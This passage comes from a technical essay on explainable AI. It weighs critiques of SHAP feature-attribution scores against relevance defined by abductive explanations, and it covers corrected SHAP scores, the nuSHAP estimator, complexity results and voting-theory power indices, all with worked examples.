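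There is at least one candidate for a meaning of the scores under which such examples would not mislead, though Huang and Marques-Silva wrote that they could think of none. Someone who knows the classifier but not the input could learn the feature values one at a time in random order, revising the expected output after each. A feature's SHAP score is the average amount by which learning its value changes that expectation. Learning an irrelevant feature's value can change it too, and a nonzero score correctly reflects this.

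But this reading has a weakness as an account of explanation. People who ask for an explanation of a prediction usually know the whole input already, so it isn't obvious why they should care how much the expectation of someone learning it piece by piece would change.

### Why relevant features can score zero

A relevant feature can have a SHAP score of zero because its positive and negative contributions cancel. For a Boolean classifier with every input possible, this is the only way it can happen. If feature i belongs to an AXp A, adding i to A \ {i} moves the average output to the prediction. This contribution is not zero and has a positive weight in the Shapley formula, so the total can be zero only if at least one other contribution moves the average away from the prediction.

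A regression tree from Létoffé and colleagues shows the cancellation in two steps, though its outputs are not Boolean. The tree outputs 1 whenever x1 = 1. When x1 = 0, it outputs −1/2 if x2 = 0 and 3/2 if x2 = 1. For the instance (1,1), the only AXp is {1}.

- With nothing else fixed, fixing x1 = 1 raises the average from 3/4 to 1.
- With x2 = 1 already fixed, fixing x1 = 1 lowers the average from 5/4 to 1.

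Each step has weight 1/2, so the score of feature 1 is 1/8 − 1/8 = 0. The irrelevant feature 2 scores 1/4.

A relevant feature can score zero only if its value raises the average output in some coalitions and lowers it in others, so that the contributions cancel. This can't happen in a monotonic Boolean classifier, because fixing a feature at 1 never lowers the average and fixing it at 0 never raises it. Relevant features therefore always have nonzero scores in these classifiers, but irrelevant features can have them too, as in x1 OR x2.

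The different-question rebuttal applies to these zeros too, but it is less convincing here. Zero is the right figure for the feature's net effect on the expected output, but a user who sees only the score cannot tell a feature that the classifier never uses from one with large effects that cancel out. In the decision tree with classes 0, 1, 4 and 7, the feature with a score of zero is the only one that determines whether the class is 1. Fixing that feature moves the average by at least 5/12 in every coalition it joins, but these changes cancel out in the score. If SHAP is meant to account for movements in the output, it does so poorly here.

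### An OR of four features

In a July 2026 talk, Marques-Silva illustrated irrelevance with the classifier x1 OR x2 OR x3 OR x4 at (0,0,0,1), where the prediction is 1. The set {4} is both the only AXp and the only CXp. When x4 = 1, the prediction stays the same whatever the values of features 1, 2 and 3, so adding them to the explanation is unnecessary. Marques-Silva called such features "absolutely unimportant".

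This is a good example for testing intuitions because it is easy to see why the output is 1 without a theory. The slides don't give the SHAP scores, but the scores are easy to calculate. Fixing any of features 1 to 3 at 0 removes one way for the output to be 1, while fixing x4 = 1 guarantees that the output is 1.

| Number of features 1–3 in the coalition | Average without feature 4 | Average with feature 4 | Contribution of feature 4 |
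|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15/16 | 1 | 1/16 |
| 1 | 7/8 | 1 | 1/8 |
| 2 | 3/4 | 1 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |

Each row has a total weight of 1/4, so feature 4 scores 1/4 × 15/16 = 15/64 ≈ 0.234. Feature 1 contributes only to coalitions without feature 4. It lowers the average by 1/16 when it joins the empty coalition, by 1/8 when it joins {2} or {3}, and by 1/4 when it joins {2,3}:

φ(1) = 1/4 × (−1/16) + 2 × 1/12 × (−1/8) + 1/12 × (−1/4) = −11/192 ≈ −0.057.

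Features 2 and 3 get the same score. The four scores add up to 1/16, which is the prediction, 1, minus the average, 15/16.

The ranking sensibly puts feature 4 first, with a score about four times the size of any other. By the critics' standard, its only fault is that the other three scores are not zero. The remaining question is whether it is informative that those three features count against the outcome.

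Suppose the classifier is an alarm that sounds if any of four detectors goes off, and only the fourth has. Someone who wants to know why the alarm is sounding needs to know about the fourth detector. The silence of the other three made an alarm less likely, but knowing this doesn't help to find the cause or stop the noise. Their negative scores are informative for someone with a different interest, such as how far this case departs from the usual one, since more than one detector has gone off in most cases in which the alarm sounds.

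The phrase "absolutely unimportant" also obscures how the three zeros matter at the instance itself. The irrelevant features 1, 2 and 3 do nothing to secure the output, but changing x4 alters the prediction only because x1, x2 and x3 are all 0. If any of them were 1, feature 4 would no longer be necessary. The definition of a CXp takes this for granted by holding the other features at their current values.

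Both approaches can reflect this dependence in their results for feature 4. At (1,1,1,1), where any one of the four values is enough to fix the output, the SHAP score of feature 4 falls from 15/64 to 1/64. In the logical approach, the feature goes from necessary to relevant but not necessary. Neither result requires a nonzero score for features 1 to 3, so the dependence alone is not a reason to prefer SHAP's negative scores to zeros.

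### The critics' replies

The critics accept that the two measures differ. In *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, Huang and Marques-Silva conclude, as a corollary of their own results, that one cannot in general relate measures of importance based on feature selection to those based on SHAP scores. They concede that someone might see no great problem in this, but argue that relevance should take precedence, because a feature that plays no part in any explanation or any minimal adversarial example should not get any importance.

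The argument depends heavily on how people read the scores. Huang and Marques-Silva take a nonzero score to mean that a feature can contribute to changing the prediction, and a score of zero to mean that it contributes nothing. On that reading, the nonzero scores of irrelevant features are false. The critics have some evidence that others read the scores similarly. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, which gives the efficiency axiom correctly, also says that people use Shapley values to "attribute relevance to features according to how the model relies on them". The word "relevance" has its everyday meaning there, but a reader could easily take it as a claim about the individual prediction being explained.

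This reply is a stronger objection to how people describe SHAP than to the scores. If the problem is a misreading, one remedy is to describe the scores better, for instance as shares of the difference between the model's output and its average output. How often users misread the scores is also an empirical question, and we can't settle it by constructing a small classifier on paper.

The critics' deeper reply is that someone has to say what the scores are good for. Huang and Marques-Silva point out that the definition is purely axiomatic and that no formal proof connects it to any property of explanations, although they allow that such properties might be hard to define. Pointing to the expected output gives the scores a meaning, but a defender still has to name a purpose that this meaning suits. Finding out why a model puts one applicant's risk above the average seems a reasonable one. The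 scores don't seem suited to telling the applicant what to change, because an irrelevant feature may have the largest score.

Létoffé and colleagues object to relying on popularity or expert review, but their objections do not apply to the rebuttal that SHAP scores answer a different question. That rebuttal is about what the scores mean, so it would hold even if nobody used SHAP.

### Objections to relevance as a standard

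The rebuttal would be stronger if relevance were itself a poor standard, and there are several reasons to think it might be. The most serious is that relevance is all-or-nothing. It depends on whether a set of features guarantees the prediction, so one exception among millions of inputs counts as much as a million exceptions.

Consider the classifier

κ = (x1 OR x2) AND (x3 OR x4 OR … OR x22)

at the input where x2 = 0 and every other feature is 1. The prediction is 1. The second bracket is false for only one of the 1,048,576 combinations of its twenty features, so fixing x1 = 1 almost guarantees the prediction. Because of that one combination, however, each AXp consists of feature 1 and one of the twenty, and all twenty are relevant. Feature 2 is irrelevant.

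The SHAP scores are about 3/8 for feature 1, about −1/8 for feature 2 and less than one ten-millionth for each of the twenty. The critics' definitions make this ranking misleading, because an irrelevant feature outranks twenty relevant ones, but it is hard to see who it would harm. The problem comes from treating any such reversal as an error, no matter how little the relevant feature matters. It doesn't come from the condition that only irrelevant features should score zero, since the twenty relevant features all have nonzero scores.

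One could relax the standard by accepting sets of features that give the same prediction with high probability. Marques-Silva lists such probabilistic explanations among the developments in the field. But they require a threshold, and whether a feature counts as relevant may depend on the threshold chosen.

Even without probabilities, there is more than one way to define an explanation. Some definitions in the theory of abduction let a user prefer certain hypotheses or attach penalties to them, which could change which features are relevant. Huang and Marques-Silva set these definitions aside because Shapley values don't account for user preferences. That is fair for the comparison, but a particular user may want something other than minimal sets.

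*Shapley Revisited* (2025), a paper on measuring how far individual facts in a database are responsible for the answer to a query, also considers SHAP and raises another objection, which is computational. If a score is zero exactly when a feature is irrelevant, computing the score also decides relevance. Deciding relevance is NP-hard even for very simple classes of classifiers, so no such score can be tractable for them unless P = NP. This is a serious practical limit, but it doesn't show that relevance is the wrong thing to measure. Exact SHAP scores are intractable in general too. For decision trees, where they are easy to compute, algorithms can also find all the CXps in polynomial time, which is enough to decide relevance.

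There is also a dispute about whether AXps are really a form of abduction. Létoffé and colleagues describe it as an emerging controversy and cite a 2025 paper on neural networks by Faezeh Labbaf and colleagues. Their own answer is to write the search for an AXp as a standard abduction problem:

- The background theory is a logical description of the classifier.
- The hypotheses are statements of the form "feature i has the instance's value".
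- The observation to explain is that the classifier gives the instance's prediction.

A solution is a set of hypotheses that is consistent with the theory and, together with it, entails the observation. Any set of these hypotheses is consistent with the theory because the instance makes them all true. A set entails the observation exactly when it guarantees the prediction, so the minimal solutions are the AXps.

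The construction shows that AXps fit the formal definition of abduction. They still differ from everyday abduction, where someone such as a doctor infers an unknown cause from its symptoms, because all the hypotheses in an AXp are known to be true from the start. In the July 2026 talk, Marques-Silva asked whether the field should "stop splitting hairs" over such matters. Whether AXps count as abduction matters little to the dispute about SHAP. If they did not, the critics could no longer appeal to the long use of relevance in research on abduction, but the same sets of features would still guarantee the same predictions.

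## The case for keeping the Shapley value and changing the game

SHAP scores come from applying Shapley's formula to one particular game, but the formula works on any other game too. In *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, presented at AAAI in 2025, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024) attribute every misleading score to that game's expected-value characteristic function, not to the Shapley value, so they keep the formula and look for a better game.

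This also filled a gap in earlier work. *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations* (2023) had used other indices to score features from their AXps, but excluded the Shapley value because it needs the worth of sets that are not minimal. The paper suggested that relaxing the definition of an explanation might get around this. Létoffé and colleagues do so by using weak abductive explanations, which need not be minimal.

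### What the game should satisfy

Létoffé and colleagues ask three things of a characteristic function:

- Value independence: the scores stay the same when someone renames the classes. The weak form covers renaming each class separately. The strong form also allows the other classes to merge with one another, as long as none of them merges with the predicted class.
- Compliance with relevance: a feature scores zero exactly when it is irrelevant.
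- Numerical neutrality: the game also works when the model's outputs are not numbers.

The expected-value game fails all three. Coding two classes as 0 and 10 instead of 0 and 1 multiplies every SHAP score by ten. A classifier that outputs iris species has no average output until someone assigns numbers to the species. The counterexamples also show that the scores do not reliably follow feature relevance.

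The proposed replacements depend only on whether an input gets the same prediction as the instance, not on the output itself. For a classifier, the same prediction means the same class. For a regression model, it means an output within a user-chosen threshold δ of the instance's output.

### The candidate games

The paper compares five games, which the table lists under descriptive names. Létoffé and colleagues call the second game's characteristic function "similarity", name the third and fourth after weak abductive and weak contrastive explanations, and give the fifth only a symbol.

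| Game | Worth of a set S | Value independence | Compliance with relevance | Numerical neutrality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected-value | Average output with S fixed | no | no | no |
| Same-prediction | Share of inputs with the same prediction when S is fixed | yes | no | yes |
| Sufficiency | 1 if fixing S guarantees the prediction, otherwise 0 | yes | yes | yes |
| Contrastive | 1 if varying only S can change the prediction, otherwise 0 | yes | yes | yes |
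| Insufficiency | 1 if fixing S does not guarantee the prediction, otherwise 0 | yes | yes | yes |

The same-prediction game is the closest to SHAP. It replaces the average output with the probability of getting the same prediction, so the numbers attached to the classes no longer affect the scores. In the decision tree with classes 0, 1, 4 and 7, which predicts 1 exactly when x1 = 1, fixing feature 1 always raises the probability of the prediction from 1/2 to 1, and fixing the other features never changes it. Feature 1 therefore scores 1/2, compared with a SHAP score of 0, and the other features score 0.

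For a classifier with outputs 0 and 1, however, this game changes at most the signs of the scores. If the prediction is 1, the game is identical to the expected-value game. If the prediction is 0, each set's worth is 1 minus its worth in the expected-value game, so every score changes sign but keeps its size. All five issues therefore remain, including the irrelevant feature with the top score. In the July 2026 talk, Marques-Silva called this game "an initial compromise".

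Existing software can handle the changed game. Létoffé and colleagues built a version of the SHAP tool, called sSHAP, that replaces the model with a function that returns 1 when the model's prediction matches its prediction for the instance being explained, and 0 otherwise. They ran both tools on all 112 instances of six small non-Boolean decision trees from the earlier counterexamples. The SHAP tool ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one in 43 instances, and sSHAP never did. This is good evidence that the class numbers caused those misrankings, but the trees came from a collection built to show such misrankings.

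The last three games in the table give the same scores, apart from the sign. The insufficiency game is 1 minus the sufficiency game, so its scores are the negatives. In the contrastive game, varying only the features in a set S can change the prediction exactly when fixing all the other features does not guarantee it. Adding a feature to S therefore changes the value of the contrastive game exactly when adding it to the remaining features changes the value of the sufficiency game. The Shapley formula gives those two coalitions equal weight, so the scores are equal. Scoring features by their part in answering "why" thus gives the same result as scoring them by their part in answering "why not". Létoffé and colleagues present a general version of this as a new theorem, though game theorists already knew that a game and its dual have the same Shapley value.

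The paper also rejects baselines, the fixed values that some versions of SHAP use instead of averages. Consider a model that outputs 1 if x1 = 1 and 2 × x2 otherwise, with the instance (1,1) and the baseline (0,0). The output is 0 with nothing fixed, 1 with feature 1 fixed, 2 with feature 2 fixed and 1 with both fixed. Feature 1 adds 1 if it is fixed first and subtracts 1 if it is fixed second, so its average contribution is 0, while feature 2 scores 1. Yet x1 = 1 guarantees the prediction on its own. When features have more than two values, baseline scores also leave out much of the model, because they use only inputs where each feature has either its baseline value or its value in the instance.

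### Corrected SHAP scores

Létoffé and colleagues settle on the sufficiency game and call its Shapley values corrected SHAP scores. These scores are zero exactly for the irrelevant features, and the proof is short.

Fixing more features never removes a guarantee, so adding a feature to a set never lowers the set's worth. Every contribution is therefore 0 or 1. Because the weights in the Shapley formula are all positive, contributions can't cancel each other, and a feature scores zero only if it is a null player, meaning that it contributes 0 to every set.

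The null players of this game are exactly the irrelevant features. A relevant feature contributes 1 when it completes an AXp. An irrelevant feature always contributes 0, because any set that guarantees the prediction contains an AXp, and that AXp guarantees the prediction without the irrelevant feature. The argument works for any number of classes and feature values.

The empty set is worth 0 and the full set is worth 1, so the corrected scores always add up to 1. If the features are added one at a time in random order, exactly one of them turns a set that does not guarantee the prediction into one that does. A feature's corrected score is the probability that it is the one that does this. Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik used the same calculation in 1954 to measure the power of voters, scoring each voter by how often their arrival turns a losing coalition into a winning one.

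For the three-feature classifier at (1,1,1), the AXps are {1,2} and {2,3}. Feature 2 completes the guarantee in four of the six orders, those in which it arrives second or third. In the other two, it arrives first and whichever feature comes next completes the guarantee. The corrected scores are therefore 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6, compared with SHAP scores of 0, 3/8 and 1/8.

Both methods rank feature 2 first, but feature 1 no longer scores zero, because its contributions to {2} and {3} no longer cancel. In the sufficiency game, feature 1 contributes 1 when added to {2}, because {1,2} guarantees the prediction and {2} alone does not. It contributes 0 when added to {3}, because neither {3} nor {1,3} guarantees the prediction.

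The table gives the scores for this and other classifiers discussed earlier, in the order of the features.

| Classifier and instance | SHAP scores | Same-prediction scores | Corrected SHAP scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three features, (1,1,1) | 0, 3/8, 1/8 | 0, 3/8, 1/8 | 1/6, 2/3, 1/6 |
| Three features, (1,0,1) | −1/4, −3/8, 1/8 | 1/4, 3/8, −1/8 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
| I5 example, (1,1,1,1) | −0.120 (three times), 0.172 | 0.120 (three times), −0.172 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0 |
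| Tree with classes 0, 1, 4, 7, at (1,1,2) | 0, 1/12, −1/2 | 1/2, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| OR of four features, (0,0,0,1) | −0.057 (three times), 0.234 | −0.057 (three times), 0.234 | 0, 0, 0, 1 |

The corrected scores also partly answer the objection that relevance treats every relevant feature alike. *Feature Relevancy, Necessity and Usefulness* (2025) notes that many features can be relevant at once, so relevance alone may be too weak to rank them. In the 22-feature classifier discussed earlier, feature 1 belongs to every AXp, and each of the twenty features in the second bracket belongs to only one. Feature 1 completes the guarantee unless it comes before all twenty in the ordering, so its corrected score is 20/21, while each of the twenty, though also relevant, scores only 1/420.

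### How nuSHAP estimates the scores

Exact corrected scores require checking every set of features, which is feasible only for small models. Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025), in *The Explanation Game*, introduced a tool called nuSHAP that estimates them. It uses a sampling method that Javier Castro, Daniel Gómez and Juan Tejada published in 2009:

1. Put the features in a random order.
2. Fix them to the instance's values one at a time in that order, testing each time whether the fixed features guarantee the prediction.
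3. Add 1 to the total of the feature that completes the guarantee, and nothing to the others.
4. Repeat with many random orders, then divide each feature's total by the number of orders.

If the test is exact, an irrelevant feature never completes a guarantee, so its estimate is 0 however few orders the tool samples. A relevant feature with a very small score can also get an estimate of 0 by chance. The user sets the permitted error and the probability of exceeding it. In their experiments, Marques-Silva and colleagues allowed a 1.5 percent probability of an error above 0.0015. Because each order adds either 0 or 1 to a feature's total, the estimate is a sample proportion, and the standard formula for proportions gives a worst case of about 660,000 orders. For a model with 100 features, testing after every arrival could take tens of millions of tests.

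Whether the method is practical therefore depends on how fast the test in step 2 runs. For some models, such as decision trees, a program can quickly check the guarantee against the model itself. For a large neural network, even a single check is a hard reasoning problem, so nuSHAP tests the guarantee only on a sample of recorded inputs, such as the training data or the inputs that the SHAP tool generated.

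A set of fixed features passes the sample-based test if it rules out every recorded input whose prediction differs from the instance's. The set rules out an input if that input differs from the instance on at least one feature in the set. The test takes time at most proportional to the number of features times the number of recorded inputs.

Marques-Silva and colleagues illustrate both parts with a decision tree on four yes/no features that predicts class 1 exactly when x1 and x2 are both 1. The instance is (1,1,1,1), and the sample contains all sixteen inputs. Suppose the features arrive in the order 3, 1, 4, 2. After features 3, 1 and 4 are fixed, one input with a different prediction remains, (1,0,1,1), so these three do not guarantee the prediction. Fixing feature 2 rules out that input, so feature 2 gets the 1 for this order. Averaged over all orders, features 1 and 2 each score 1/2,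 and features 3 and 4 score 0. With the class numbers chosen for the example, the SHAP scores for the same instance are 0 for features 1 and 2, −0.042 for feature 3 and −0.208 for feature 4.

### What the sample-based test gives up

In that example the sample covers every possible input, so the test is exact. Marques-Silva and colleagues describe explanations based on a partial sample as "data-accurate, but not model-accurate". A set may pass only because the sample lacks an input that would make it fail.

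This is a large concession because it undoes the property that motivated the corrected scores. Suppose a model outputs x1 and ignores x2, the instance is (1,1), and the recorded inputs are (1,1) and (0,0). Fixing x2 = 1 rules out (0,0), the only recorded input with a different prediction. On this sample, {2} therefore passes the test just as {1} does, and both features score 1/2 even though the model never uses x2. The same can happen in real data whenever two features always change together.

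Real-valued features cause a related problem because recorded inputs rarely match the instance's value exactly. Fixing any one feature may then rule out every recorded input, in which case every feature would pass the test on its own and get the same score. The definitions avoid this by letting the user decide how close two values must be to count as the same, but the scores then also depend on that choice.

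Marques-Silva and colleagues write that nuSHAP is guaranteed not to mislead. When nuSHAP uses a partial sample, that guarantee applies only to relevance within the sample, whereas the counterexamples to SHAP concern relevance in the model. The comparison on trained models, in which the results of nuSHAP and the SHAP tool often differ, used the sample-based test. In July 2026, Marques-Silva described nuSHAP as still a prototype.

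### The cost of exact scores

A corrected score is zero if and only if the feature is irrelevant, so computing the scores exactly is at least as hard as deciding relevance. The difficulty of deciding relevance depends on how the classifier is represented.

Huang and Marques-Silva report that deciding relevance is Σ2p-complete in general. This class lies one level above NP and contains problems of deciding whether some choice works against every response. Here the choice is a set of features, and the responses are the inputs that agree with the instance on that set. The result has a precedent in the logic of abduction. *Complexity of Faceted Explanations in Propositional Abduction* (2025) cites a 1995 proof by Thomas Eiter and Georg Gottlob that relevance is Σ2p-hard when the background theory can be any propositional formula.

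The problem becomes somewhat easier for d-DNNF circuits, which are logical circuits where the inputs to an AND gate never share a variable and the inputs to an OR gate are never true at the same time. These restrictions make averages easy to compute, so exact SHAP scores can be computed in polynomial time. Checking whether a given set of features guarantees the prediction is also quick, but finding the right set to check can still be hard, and deciding relevance is NP-complete.

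Therefore, no algorithm can compute corrected scores for all d-DNNF circuits in polynomial time unless P = NP. In February 2023, before anyone had proposed the corrected scores, Huang and Marques-Silva argued that any version of the Shapley value that respected relevance would probably be intractable on these circuits, and they treated this as a reason to doubt that a repair was possible. The later papers propose corrected scores despite this intractability. Scores from the same-prediction game can still be computed in polynomial time on these circuits, but they do not respect relevance.

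For decision trees, relevance is easy to decide because one can find all the CXps by checking the leaves. To reach a leaf with a different prediction, the features on which the instance conflicts with the path to that leaf would have to change. Each such leaf therefore gives a set of features, and the sets that contain no other are the CXps. *Feature Relevancy, Necessity and Usefulness* extends an efficient algorithm from trees with only categorical features to a broader class. It also reports that deciding relevance is NP-complete for free binary decision diagrams, which resemble decision trees whose branches can merge.

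Being able to decide quickly whether a feature is relevant does not guarantee that its corrected score can be computed quickly. The same paper proves that counting the AXps that contain a given feature is #P-complete even for Boolean decision trees. That count is not the corrected score, but the result shows that measuring a feature's role can be much harder than detecting it. Létoffé and colleagues gave a polynomial-time algorithm for models written out as complete tables, but such tables double in size with every added yes/no feature. In their April 2026 overview, they described exact computation as an open research topic and knew of no polynomial-time algorithm for the families of models on which exact SHAP scores are tractable.

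### How much the change of game settles

The most obvious objection is that the repair assumes the standard in dispute. Compliance with relevance is one of the requirements, and the sufficiency game is built from the same guarantees that define relevance, so it is unsurprising that its scores comply. Their compliance is no evidence that a score should measure relevance, and it gives someone who thinks SHAP measures something else no reason to change their mind.

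The construction shows that Shapley's axioms and relevance are compatible. The counterexamples alone might have suggested that anyone who cares about relevance has to give up the Shapley value. The other two requirements also have independent support, since class names are usually arbitrary and an explanation should not change because somebody numbered the classes differently. A defender of SHAP could adopt the same-prediction game for this reason without accepting any claim about relevance.

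Value independence is less convincing for regression, where the output values are meaningful. If a model predicts house prices, a change of $100,000 matters more than one of $1,000, but the sufficiency game treats them alike if both exceed the threshold.

The choice of threshold can also change the scores. The earlier regression tree outputs 1 when x1 = 1, and otherwise −1/2 or 3/2 depending on x2. At (1,1), a threshold just below 1/2 gives corrected scores of 1 for x1 and 0 for x2. At exactly 1/2, the output 3/2 counts as similar to 1, so fixing x2 = 1 also guarantees a similar output, and both features score 1/2. Létoffé and colleagues state a threshold of 1/2 in the 2024 paper, but their results for this tree require a slightly smaller one.

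Corrected scores lose the size of an effect for classifiers too. Suppose one model outputs x1 and another outputs the OR of twenty features, and both are explained at an instance where x1 = 1 and any other features are 0. Feature 1 has a corrected score of 1 in both models. The first model outputs 1 for half of all inputs, and the second for all but one of 1,048,576. The SHAP scores of feature 1 are 1/2 and about 1/20, and the lower score reflects that the second prediction was almost certain anyway. The corrected scores leave out this information, which someone would need to understand why this case came out differently from most.

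The corrected scores are also never negative, so they cannot show that one feature raised a risk estimate and another lowered it. This may be a small loss for a yes/no decision, because users can easily misread the sign of an irrelevant feature's score, but for a risk estimate the direction is often what people most want to know. The corrected scores suit someone who asks which features secure a prediction, but they are a poor substitute for SHAP scores when someone wants to know how far and in which direction each feature moved the output.

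Changing the game also weakens the argument for using Shapley's formula at all. Additivity has a natural meaning in the expected-value game: if a model's output is the sum of two other models' outputs, its SHAP scores are the sums of theirs. But the sum of two sufficiency games is not a sufficiency game, because its full set is worth 2, so the additivity axiom never applies within this class. The remaining axioms do not determine a unique formula. Pradeep Dubey restored uniqueness for games of this kind in 1975 with a different axiom, but that axiom needs its own justification, and other indices from voting theory can be applied to the same game.

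## The case for scoring features by power indices over abductive explanations

Voting theorists have many formulas for measuring a voter's power, and several apply directly to explanations. Features correspond to voters, and a set of features is a winning coalition if fixing their values guarantees the prediction. The AXps are the minimal winning coalitions, meaning that removing any feature makes the coalition lose. A power index turns the list of AXps, which doesn't rank the features, into one number for each feature.

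Different indices can give different rankings, as a small classifier shows:

κ = x1 OR (x2 AND x3) OR (x2 AND x4), explained at (1,1,1,1).

The prediction is 1, and the AXps are {1}, {2,3} and {2,4}. The features behave like committee members with 3, 2, 1 and 1 votes, where a motion needs 3 votes to pass. Member 1 can pass it alone, member 2 needs member 3 or member 4, and members 3 and 4 don't have enough votes between them. Member 1 needs no help, but member 2 belongs to more minimal winning coalitions, so it isn't obvious which has more power.

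In this committee, unlike most real ones, two coalitions with no member in common, such as {1} and {2,3}, can both win. Assemblies usually prevent this by requiring more than half of the votes. It is common in classifiers, so intuitions about political power may be a poor guide to how much features matter.

### Counting AXps

In their February 2023 preprint, Huang and Marques-Silva suggested counting the abductive explanations (AXps) that contain a feature and giving small ones more weight. *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations* points out that they proposed no concrete measure. Two groups independently supplied formulas later that year.

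Yu, Ignatiev and Stuckey (2023), in *On Formal Feature Attribution and Its Approximation*, define the formal feature attribution (FFA) of a feature as the share of AXps that contain it:

FFA(i) = (number of AXps containing i) / (number of AXps).

In one example, a model adds up the outputs of three small decision trees and predicts an income below $50,000 if the total is negative. For one person, the abductive explanations (AXps) are {education, working hours} and {education, marital status}. Education is in both, so its formal feature attribution (FFA) is 1. Working hours and marital status are in one each, so they score 1/2, and the other three features score 0.

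Even a non-expert can understand this score, as Yu and colleagues argue. But it is as all-or-nothing as the AXps. With education and working hours fixed, the highest total the other features can produce is −0.001, so these two features only just guarantee the prediction. If one tree's output were slightly higher, they would no longer form an AXp, and the scores could change considerably even though the model would be almost the same.

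In the four-feature example, the FFA scores are 1/3, 2/3, 1/3 and 1/3. Feature 2 comes first because it belongs to two AXps, and it makes no difference that feature 1 needs no partner. To take size into account, Yu and colleagues also define a weighted version, in which each AXp divides one unit equally among its members:

WFFA(i) = (sum of 1/|S| over the AXps S containing i) / (number of AXps).

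The scores are now 1/3, 1/3, 1/6 and 1/6, so features 1 and 2 tie.

*Axiomatic Aggregations* arrives at the same two measures but uses their names from voting theory, calling the plain count the Holler–Packel index and the weighted count the Deegan–Packel index. It doesn't divide by the number of AXps, but this doesn't change the ranking for any one instance. It also proposes a responsibility index, which is 1 divided by the size of the smallest AXp containing the feature, or 0 if there is none. In the example, the features score 1, 1/2, 1/2 and 1/2, so feature 1 ranks first.

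The paper motivates these scores with a rule that approves a loan if the applicant is over 20 and wants it for education, or has a credit score above 700, or has more than $50,000 in the bank. For an applicant who meets all three conditions, the abductive explanations are {age, purpose}, {credit score} and {bank balance}. The paper suggests credit score is arguably more relevant than age because it is enough on its own. The Deegan–Packel and responsibility indices also rank credit score above age, but the Holler–Packel index gives all four features the same score.

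### What the axioms single out

*Axiomatic Aggregations* proves that each of its three indices is the only one that satisfies a certain set of conditions. The Holler–Packel and Deegan–Packel indices share three of these:

- Minimal monotonicity: a feature's score cannot fall if it keeps all its AXps and perhaps gains more, and it stays the same if the feature has exactly the same AXps as before. This applies across instances and models, whatever other AXps there are.
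- Symmetry: renumbering the features does not change their scores.
- Null feature: a feature in no AXp scores zero.

The fourth condition sets the total of the scores. Before division, this total is the number of AXps for the Deegan–Packel index and the sum of the AXps' sizes for the Holler–Packel index.

The proof is by induction on the number of AXps. If there is a single AXp with k members, features outside it score zero and, by symmetry, its members share the total equally, so each scores 1/k under the first total and 1 under the second. If there are several AXps, consider a feature that is missing from at least one of them, and a new classifier whose only AXps are the ones that contain this feature. By monotonicity, the feature has the same score in both classifiers, and the new classifier has fewer AXps, so an earlier step has already determined that score. Any features that belong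 to every AXp then share the rest of the total equally.

The two indices thus differ only in the total they distribute. Deegan–Packel divides one unit among the members of each AXp, while Holler–Packel gives each member a full unit. The theorems make this choice explicit but give no reason to prefer either total.

The paper also proves that scores satisfying the first three conditions cannot always sum to 1. If {1,2} is the only AXp, features 1 and 2 must score 1/2 each. Suppose another classifier has the AXps {1,2} and {3,4}. Monotonicity keeps features 1 and 2 at 1/2, and the same argument gives features 3 and 4 a score of 1/2 each, so the total is 2.

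Corrected SHAP scores always add up to 1, so they must break one of the conditions. They break monotonicity, because the scores of features 1 and 2 fall from 1/2 to 1/4 when the second AXp appears. The drop seems reasonable if a score should express how much the guarantee depends on a feature, since the second AXp also guarantees the prediction, but less so if the score should describe the feature's own AXps, which haven't changed.

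The responsibility index has different axioms. Its monotonicity condition depends only on the size of a feature's smallest AXp, and a feature whose only AXp is itself must score 1. When several features are merged into one, the merged feature's score may not exceed the sum of its parts' scores, and it equals that sum if those parts form the smallest AXp for each of them.

### Counting the sets in which a feature is critical

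The indices so far use only the AXps. In *From SHAP Scores to Feature Importance Scores*, Létoffé, Huang and colleagues (2024) add four more from voting theory, which also use sufficient sets that are not minimal. A feature is critical in a set if the set guarantees the prediction but would not without that feature. Every member of an AXp is critical in it, but a feature can also be critical in a larger set. In the example, feature 1 is critical in {1,3}, where feature 3 is superfluous.

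With n features, the four indices score feature i as follows. Each sum runs over the sets S in which i is critical.

- Shapley–Shubik: the sum of (|S| − 1)! (n − |S|)! / n!. This is the corrected SHAP score.
- Banzhaf: the number of such sets, divided by 2ⁿ⁻¹. If every other feature is fixed or free with equal probability, this is the probability that fixing i makes the difference.
- Johnston: the sum of 1/c, where c is the number of critical features in S. Each set thus divides one unit among its critical members.
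- Andjiga: the sum of 1/|S|, divided by the number of weak abductive explanations.

In the example, feature 1 is critical in five sets: {1}, {1,2}, {1,3}, {1,4} and {1,3,4}. Feature 2 is critical in {2,3}, {2,4} and {2,3,4}, and features 3 and 4 are critical in one set each. The table lists the scores in the order of the features. The last column gives the scores from applying the same formulas to the CXps, {1,2} and {1,3,4}, and to the larger sets that contain them.

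| Index | Scores from AXps | Scores from CXps |
|---|---|---|
| Holler–Packel (FFA) | 1/3, 2/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1, 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 |
| Deegan–Packel (WFFA) | 1/3, 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 | 5/12, 1/4, 1/6, 1/6 |
| Responsibility | 1, 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2, 1/3, 1/3 |
| Shapley–Shubik | 7/12, 3/12, 1/12, 1/12 | 7/12, 3/12, 1/12, 1/12 |
| Banzhaf | 5/8, 3/8, 1/8, 1/8 | 5/8, 3/8, 1/8, 1/8 |
| Johnston | 5, 2, 1/2, 1/2 | 17/6, 3/2, 1/3, 1/3 |
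| Andjiga | 17/66, 8/66, 3/66, 3/66 | 7/20, 7/30, 1/15, 1/15 |

All seven indices give zero to exactly the irrelevant features, because an irrelevant feature belongs to no AXp and is critical in no set. None depends on the numbers assigned to the classes. Létoffé and colleagues regard these two properties as mandatory, so their mandatory requirements can't be used to choose between the indices. In this example, the four indices based on critical sets all rank feature 1 clearly first.

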